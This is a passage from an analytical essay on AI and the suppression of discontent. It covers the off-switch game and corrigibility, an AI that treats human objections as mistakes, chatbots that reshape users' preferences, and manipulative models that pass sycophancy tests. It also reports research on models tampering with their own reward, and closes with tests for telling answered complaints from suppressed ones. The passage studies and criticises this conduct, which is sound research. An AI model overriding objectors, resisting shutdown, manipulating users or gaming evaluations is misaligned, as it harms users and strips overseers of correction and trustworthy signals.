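By waiting, the AI gains 4 on average. Her objection helps it because it reveals that the action would have cost her 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI like this never does worse by waiting for a person who always chooses what is best for herself. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. In general, the gain is:

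gain = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here *U* is the value of the action to the person, π(*U*) is the probability that she allows it, and E means the average over everything the AI considers possible. The last term is the value of the AI's better alternative, either acting at once or switching off.

The AI has a reason to wait for the person's permission only if it is uncertain about what she wants. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would learn nothing from her permission, and waiting would only risk her stopping it by mistake. Developers can't solve this by making an AI doubt everything, because an AI that knows nothing about what people want is useless to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. If the AI could learn what she wants another way, it would have less reason to wait for her.

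### An AI that takes the objector to be confused

People make mistakes, and sometimes an AI should overrule them. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an AI can also wrongly conclude that an adult's objection is a mistake.

Suppose the AI in the worked example expects the person to make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, while acting at once is still worth 2.

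| Error rate the AI expects | Value of waiting | Value of acting after she objects | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | −10 | Waits, and stops if she objects |
| 10% | 5 | −7.1 | Waits, and stops if she objects |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | Has no preference |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Acts without waiting |
| 90% | −3 | 8.6 | Acts, and treats an objection as encouragement |

If the AI assumes she is wrong 50% of the time, her objection is no more informative than a coin toss, and the AI still expects the action to be worth 2. If it assumes she is wrong 90% of the time, it treats her "no" as evidence that the action is good. The Serbsky psychiatrists reasoned similarly when they treated General Grigorenko's defence of his opinions as a symptom.

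The table uses only the AI's own estimates. If the person makes no mistakes, an AI that thinks she is confused gives her an average of 2 when she could have had 6, and its estimates give it no reason to change. In this example, the AI waits only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would go ahead without her even if it expected her to be wrong just over 1% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

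This could easily happen in customer service. Ms. C. was probably angrier and less coherent after 50 hours on the phone than after one. Software that counts anger as a sign of confusion would give the least weight to the customers it had treated worst, because they are likely to be the angriest.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects more generally that the reassuring result assumes the AI's model is correct. The off-switch game belongs to a wider approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Carey's examples contain a programming error in how the AI calculates value, but he notes that a wrong starting belief about what the person wants could cause the same problems.

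In Carey's main example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. One AI in ten has a reversed sign in its code, so it calculates that the action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty AI rates the action above shutting down, whatever the person tells it. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 she can gain at best. If the AI has to obey an order to shut down, she can choose a safer plan worth 0.9 on average. For this reason, Carey wants the shutdown mechanism to be a small, separate piece of code that engineers can check thoroughly. This safeguard is incomplete, because a faulty AI could still prefer plans in which nobody has the chance to stop it.

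*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that Carey's objection did not lead researchers to abandon the approach. That is fair, but an AI with a wrong model of people may have no reason to listen to their objections, and that is when they most need it to.

### Changing what people want

In the off-switch game, what the person wants is fixed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

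Researchers usually describe an AI's decisions with a set of possible situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of functions, *R*θ, where θ stands for a person's current preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, so the person may give the same event a low score today and a high score next year.

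Suppose a lonely woman asks a chatbot for help, and it can either encourage her to meet people or keep her company every evening. After a year of its company, she would care less about meeting people.

| What the chatbot does | Score by her preferences now | Score by her preferences in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages her to meet people | 8 | 8 |
| Keeps her company every evening | 4 | 9 |

A system trained on her year-end rating would keep her company, although she would object to that plan today. Its score would be higher partly because it had changed her.

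It isn't obvious which preferences should count. Counting only her present preferences would protect her here, but the same rule would count against a teacher whose reluctant pupil comes to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues show that when people's preferences can change, existing training methods may systematically reward AI systems for influencing them in questionable ways.

A third way for a company to reduce the 60 complaints would be to persuade half of the complainers that the fault is normal and not worth minding. It would again receive 30 complaints, but this would be harder to detect than people giving up on complaining, because a survey could find those who were still unhappy, while people who no longer minded would say they were satisfied.

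There is little evidence so far that chatbots change people's values in this way. Williams and colleagues describe their models as exploiting flaws in users' ratings, and reserve the term "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to the users themselves. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs, but no clear case of someone whose value judgements Claude had distorted. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not see the change as harmful.

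### From users to developers and regulators

Developers and regulators judge AI systems too. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, requires it to tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.

Training on approval has already misled developers indirectly. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o because users liked it, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to influence the company. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Models trained with only 2% of users susceptible to manipulation scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour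 in place. A developer who relied on these tests would have been wrongly reassured, but only as a side effect, because the training never rewarded the models for passing them.

There is much less evidence that a model can go from pleasing users to interfering with its own training. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks, starting with sycophancy, to see whether they would go on to tamper with their own reward. The models did so very rarely, even though the researchers designed the tasks to encourage it.

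Paid evaluators are harder to target individually than users are. A model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what persuades evaluators on average. This protection is weaker when evaluators have long conversations with the model, because they may reveal a lot about themselves.

None of these experiments involved a regulator. A regulator's opinion does not normally enter a model's training, so a model would have to apply habits it had learned elsewhere to regulators. Williams and colleagues saw some carry-over between their settings. For example, a model trained to give users bad advice also lied about failed bookings. But those tests still used individual simulated users, and it is only an inference that the same habits would extend to officials, who have more time, more expertise and access to other evidence.

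A chatbot could mislead a regulator it never interacts with by discouraging customers from complaining. If 60 of the 100 customers affected by a fault would normally complain, but the chatbot discourages half of them, the regulator may see 30 complaints and conclude that the company has repaired the fault for 50 customers, when all 100 still have it.

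## How to tell answering discontent from suppressing it

A company can report the same fall in complaints whether it repairs a fault or wears its customers down. To tell which happened, an outsider has to look at what the company did with the complaints. Five questions help, though each gives the wrong answer in some hard cases.

### Does the report reach someone who can change the cause?

A complaint about being billed twice can lead to a correction only if it reaches someone who can correct bills. Many institutions send it to someone whose job is to calm the customer down. *On Cooling the Mark Out*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952), compares this job to a role in confidence tricks. After taking a victim's money, one of the tricksters may stay behind to console him, so that he accepts the loss and doesn't go to the police. Goffman thought restaurant hostesses and the complaint departments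 of large stores did much the same. A manager may listen patiently because a complaint tends to weaken once the customer has fully expressed it. The institution can also stall, offer another chance or pay compensation.

According to Goffman, people whose job is to console those who complain avoid guilt by telling themselves that complaints are "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury". They don't entirely succeed, because it is hard to ignore the suffering of someone who comes to you with it. An employee who has consoled forty customers about the same billing error may therefore ask her manager to fix it. A chatbot can console the fortieth customer as easily as the first, so a company that replaces the employee with one loses this pressure to fix errors unless it sends the complaints to a person.

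The feminist scholar Sara Ahmed studied how universities absorb complaints. *Complaint as Feminist Pedagogy* (Ahmed, 2021) describes a master's student who complained about a professor's teaching. The course convenor replied that such complaints came in every year, and the student asked why it was still happening. A junior lecturer who would need the professor's support for promotion also warned her that he was "an important man". Her complaint had reached people who knew about the problem but had good reason to leave it alone. In another case, a lecturer returning from sick leave had to repeat her complaint through four channels that did not communicate with each other, and she ended up with "just a file".

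An institution can also let people voice a complaint instead of fixing the problem. In *Nodding as a Non-Performative* (2019), a post on her blog feministkilljoys, Ahmed describes students who complained about professors' behaviour at research events. The same professors then held an open meeting to let the students express themselves. Ahmed calls this "institutional venting", though she grants that people sometimes need to vent.

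Nguyen (2022), in *Book Review*, reports that Ahmed's book *Complaint!* (2021) draws on 18 written statements and 40 interviews with people involved in formal complaints. People whose complaints led to a quick repair had less reason to come forward, and Ahmed tells the stories from the complainants' side. Spectre's *Feminist Horror Scripts* (2022) calls the book a tale of "inevitable prefigured doom", roughly what such a sample would produce. The interviews show how a procedure can take in a complaint without resolving it, but not how often this happens.

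This test doesn't work when nobody can change the cause of the discontent. Suppose a storage company has permanently deleted a man's only photographs of his late wife. An apology and compensation may be all it can offer, and offering them is not suppression. The company should still tell him the truth about the loss and make sure it doesn't delete anyone else's photographs.

### Does the action change the cause or the person?

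One test is whether a response removes the reason to complain or only makes people less able or willing to complain. Correcting a bill removes the reason. A longer complaint form makes complaining harder, and a soothing message may make the customer less willing to do it. The test follows from the definition of suppression, but actions that most people would defend can fail it.

A landlord who stops taking a tenant's calls because she threatens his staff makes it harder for her to object, but his staff need the protection. As long as he still makes the repairs she asked for, he has not suppressed her complaint.

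A suicidal user is a harder case. Her despair may come from losing her job, which a chatbot can't give back, and changing how she feels may save her life. But she may also have a complaint that someone can act on, such as an illegal dismissal. The need to calm her doesn't justify discouraging her from pursuing it.

The test also goes wrong when a complaint is mistaken. If a customer thinks the company has charged her twice, but the second charge is for another month, the company has nothing to correct. An employee who explains this makes her less willing to object, and rightly so. The test therefore has to distinguish explaining something to a person from manipulating her.

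### Is the action disclosed, and can the person contest it?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It contrasts this with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she offers overtime pay or argues that customers shop later in summer, and coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who refuses. In both cases they know what she is doing and can take it into account. Manipulation would prevent this because they would not notice or understand how she was influencing them.

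Susser and colleagues list three features of manipulative practices: the influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, and it targets particular people. Only the first is strictly necessary, but the others make the practice more effective and more worrying. By this standard, an openly offered discount is persuasion, but arranging an easy win for a player because software predicts she is about to quit is manipulation if she believes the match is ordinary.

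A company doesn't have to explain every psychological mechanism it uses. Susser and colleagues point out that people understand roughly why a cigarette packet has a frightening picture on it. They would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put it there. Likewise, the game company could keep its formula secret as long as players knew it arranged some matches.

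Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be completely open. In one of his examples, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, knowing that she will feel guilty and cancel. A companion chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" is just as open. Klenk also points out that, on the hidden-influence view, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as its target sees through it. Companies could then respond to criticism by teaching customers to spot their tricks, while continuing to use them. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging a company's practices rather than whether each attempt succeeds, but their view still doesn't count the open guilt trip as manipulation.

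Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if

1. he aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. he does not care whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so.

Klenk's definition of manipulation fits software trained to keep people talking, because the software is rewarded equally whether or not a user has a good reason to stay. The definition also covers parents who distract a toddler, which Klenk accepts because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. It is therefore more useful for identifying manipulation than for deciding whether to forbid it. Susser and colleagues also accept that manipulation can be justified, for instance to stop a kidnapper, but they insist that it still does harm, which people must weigh against the benefit.

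Telling people they are being watched can be dangerous. A man who plans to shoot someone may act sooner or hide better if a security team tells him it is watching him. An independent reviewer could approve the secrecy for a limited time, and the team could tell him later if he turned out to be harmless.

Telling people about an AI system can also silence them, as the reported warnings about AI monitoring at the US Environmental Protection Agency may have done. Disclosure protects people only if they can challenge the system without being punished.

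### Who defines the category, and does it include disagreement with them?

Soviet psychiatrists used a diagnosis so loosely defined that they could treat criticism of the state as a symptom. A company does something similar if its managers define "toxic" to include criticism of managers.

A category can also discredit a person before anyone checks what she says. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less weight than it deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* whom a white jury convicts despite clear evidence of his innocence. Software can have the same effect without holding any beliefs. If biased training labels lead it to classify a dialect as hostile, and the company answers hostile messages last, speakers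 of that dialect wait longer because of how they write.

Fricker also describes people who lack the shared concepts to explain what happened to them. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept harassing her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so when she applied for unemployment benefits she could only cite personal reasons, and the authorities rejected her claim. A complaint form with a fixed menu can cause the same problem, because software that must sort every complaint into "billing", "delivery" or "other" will not detect a new kind of fault.

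Ignoring people can also produce the behaviour that discredits them. In a 2020 essay for Versopolis, Ahmed observes that when people have to shout because nobody listens, others hear only the shouting. In *Can't complain?*, Lacey interviews Ahmed about cases including Grenfell Tower in London, where residents complained about fire safety and those in charge ignored them or treated the complaints as malicious. A fire there killed 72 people in 2017.

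But giving someone's word less weight is not always unjust, because some complainants lie or are mistaken. Fricker's charge applies only where prejudice is the reason. Believing every complainant would not work either. In one of Ahmed's cases, a student introduced an academic as a lesbian head of department. Some colleagues then seemed to think the academic was pushing an agenda, and members of the department informally complained that she was a bully. An institution that automatically believed complainants would have sided with those members. Institutions have to investigate the claim itself, however angry or sympathetic the complainant is.

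Abuse of staff is a hard case because the staff who receive it should help define it, but they may also be the people a complaint criticises. An outside body can review the definition and check how staff apply it. How they apply it matters because even a narrow rule against threats can suppress criticism if staff enforce it only against critics.

### Can the person still leave?

A company that ignores a customer's complaints still risks losing her if she can cancel easily, but an institution may be glad to see her go. Goffman's restaurant hostess wants an unhappy customer to eat quietly or, failing that, to leave quietly for another restaurant. A university may likewise be relieved when a lecturer resigns instead of pursuing a complaint.

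Leaving may also solve nothing. A tenant may not be able to afford another home, and a user attached to GPT-4o can't take the model with her. A more informative question is what someone would lose by leaving, and whether she could take her records, money or work with her.

Sometimes an institution should try to delay a person's departure. If a user says she is about to kill herself and then says goodbye, a chatbot that urges her to stay until she has reached a crisis line differs from a companion app that pleads with everyone who tries to leave. The exception should require specific signs of danger, or an app could classify any sad user as an emergency.

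People can also leave and keep complaining. When Ahmed resigned from her university, she published her reasons, and others then came to her with their complaints. An agreement that pays someone to leave quietly prevents this, even though the person leaves freely.

### What an institution loses when people hide their discontent

An institution that punishes criticism may know less about how much support it has. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. A government can therefore look secure and then suddenly lose its support after a small event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

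Suppose ten employees all dislike a new policy. The first will object even if nobody else does. The second and third will each object only once two others have, the fourth once three others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first employee objects, so management concludes that the policy has 90% support. Then the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other objector. She speaks up, which makes two, so the third joins, then the fourth, and soon all ten are objecting, even though nobody's opinion of the policy has changed.

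Kuran later applied this argument to the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe, which surprised even the people who took part because few knew how many others shared their opinion. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that people dislike falsifying their preferences because it burdens them. That gives them a reason to stop once it seems safe.

Most companies are not at risk of a revolution, but they can lose information and effort in the same way. Goffman describes workers who "turn sour", meaning they accept a disappointment and do what their job requires but withdraw their enthusiasm and goodwill. Software that analyzes their messages might not detect this withdrawal.

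A government might try to avoid surprises by using AI to read messages that people think are private. This could reveal opinions they hide in public, but only until they suspect the monitoring and move their conversations elsewhere, as some American federal employees did.

Unpopular governments can survive under Kuran's theory, and many have lasted for decades. Because people hide their private opinions, it is hard to tell in advance which governments are fragile. A government can prevent the chain reaction without becoming more popular if it keeps people from learning how many others agree with them. This may be one reason Chinese censors left much individual criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together.

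### When institutions need people less

All of this assumes that the institution suffers when people withhold their work, money or cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could make institutions much less dependent on people. They think that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

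Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave governments reason to provide education and extend political rights, and that even autocrats need some public support or acquiescence. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens. AI could also give it more influence over what they believe and make it harder for them to organise.

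A strike shows how this could weaken complaints. If 500 employees answer all of a company's calls, a strike stops the service. If chatbots take over nine-tenths of the calls, a strike by all the remaining employees stops only a tenth of the service. The employees may be just as angry and united, but the company loses far less by ignoring them. The sudden surge of opposition Kuran describes would then be less dangerous to the institution, even if it came as a surprise.

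Kulveit and colleagues do not expect competition to correct this. Companies that insist on close human oversight could lose business to those that do not, and companies that grow rich from automation could use their money to influence the government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if progress continues, it is unclear whether people would lose political influence. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote, so people can keep influence after their labour stops mattering. But those democracies still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows how well voting would protect citizens if almost nobody's work were needed.

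The argument is a forecast, but it shows a weakness in appeals to an institution's self-interest. A company that listens to people only because ignoring them would hurt it may stop listening when that is no longer true. Legal duties to answer complaints would not depend on the company's self-interest, although someone would still have to enforce them.

### Safeguards that outsiders can check

An institution can track whether it fixed the cause of each complaint by recording the fault and keeping the case open until someone confirms the repair. An auditor can check a sample of closed cases against the actual bills or roofs. England's Housing Ombudsman requires something similar of landlords. The requirement gives tenants and auditors something specific to check, though it isn't evidence of better repairs.

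**Sampling people who did not complain.** Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10,000 customers have a faulty bill and 600 of them complain. The next year only 300 complain. The company has either corrected half the faulty bills or discouraged half the complainers. If an auditor checks the bills of 400 randomly chosen customers, she should find about 20 faulty ones in the first case and about 40 in the second. These numbers will vary a little by chance, but she can usually tell which happened. She should check the bills rather than ask customers, who may not have noticed the error or may have come to accept it.

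**Keeping randomly chosen groups free of intervention** is the safeguard with the best evidence. The South American phone company learned from a comparison with customers it had not called that its calls were driving people away. The method shows only how an intervention changes people's behaviour, so a company must also measure whether their problem remains. It would be wrong to leave a suicidal user without help for the sake of a comparison, but a company could randomly assign such users to one of two kinds of help when it doesn't know which is better.

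**Limiting the reuse of scores.** A company could keep a frustration count only as a monthly total, delete the individual records and forbid its sales and personnel departments to use the data. Auditors could check who had opened it. Deleting the individual records prevents the company from misusing them later, while legal limits alone may take effect too late, as they did for the federal employee records that DOGE received.

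One sign that discontent is being answered is **a complaint channel that the criticised party does not run**. AT&T began correcting Ms. C.'s bill only after a consumer group took up her complaint, though one case can't show how often this works. An independent channel achieves little if the institution can ignore its findings, as the Soviet authorities did when one panel found General Grigorenko sane. The outside body needs access to the records and the power to order a remedy, or at least to publish the institution's refusal to provide one.

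**Human appeal.** A person can consider context that a classifier never received, such as the information about dialect that changed workers' judgements of tweets. But a human reviewer is no safeguard if she must obey the people who made the first decision, as the psychiatrist who committed the Soviet critic Sobolev obeyed the police. Auditors can test an appeal system by slipping in cases with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers correct. A low rate of successful appeals is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean either that the first decisions were good or that reviewers uphold every decision.

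These checks work better together. A company could pass an audit of its closed complaints and still discourage people from complaining, which only a sample of other customers would reveal.

### The tests applied to four cases

Anthropic's frustration log counts swearing and similar phrases in Claude Code. A retention offer gives a discount to a customer whom software flags as likely to leave. OpenAI rerouted an emotional ChatGPT conversation to another model. A Chinese contractor used Claude to score articles for political sensitivity, probably for government clients. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence calls for a stronger response in politics than in shopping, so the political scoring deserves the strictest standard.

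| Test | Frustration log | Retention offer | Rerouted conversation | Political-sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report reach someone who can change the cause? | Yes, but it does not show what went wrong | Only if the company also asks why she wants to leave | Another model may handle distress better, but it cannot act on a complaint about OpenAI | It may reach officials, but it measures how awkward the item is for them |
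| Does the action change the cause or the person? | Counting changes neither | It changes the cause if the problem is price, and otherwise only her willingness to leave | It changes the answer she gets, which may protect her, but leaves any complaint about the product | Some briefings recommended enforcement, which acts on people and leaves the cause in place |
| Is it disclosed, and can she contest it? | Users learned of it from a leak, and can't correct a wrong flag | She sees the offer and can refuse it, but does not see the score | OpenAI announced the plan, but did not clearly mark each switch or let users turn it off | No |
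| Who defines the category, and does it include disagreement with them? | Anthropic does, and swearing at Anthropic counts along with any other swearing | The company does, and the score predicts leaving, not disagreement | OpenAI does, and "emotional topics" can include anger at OpenAI | The contractor does, for clients whom the articles may criticise |
| Can she still leave? | Yes | Yes, if cancelling is easy | Yes, but she cannot take the old model with her | Often not, and critics abroad may still face monitoring |
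| Overall | Detection without suppression, unless the company reuses the flag against individuals | An answer if it deals with her reason for leaving, and otherwise placation | Defensible for acute danger, but suppressive if it diverts ordinary complaints | A tool for suppression when officials use it to act against critics |
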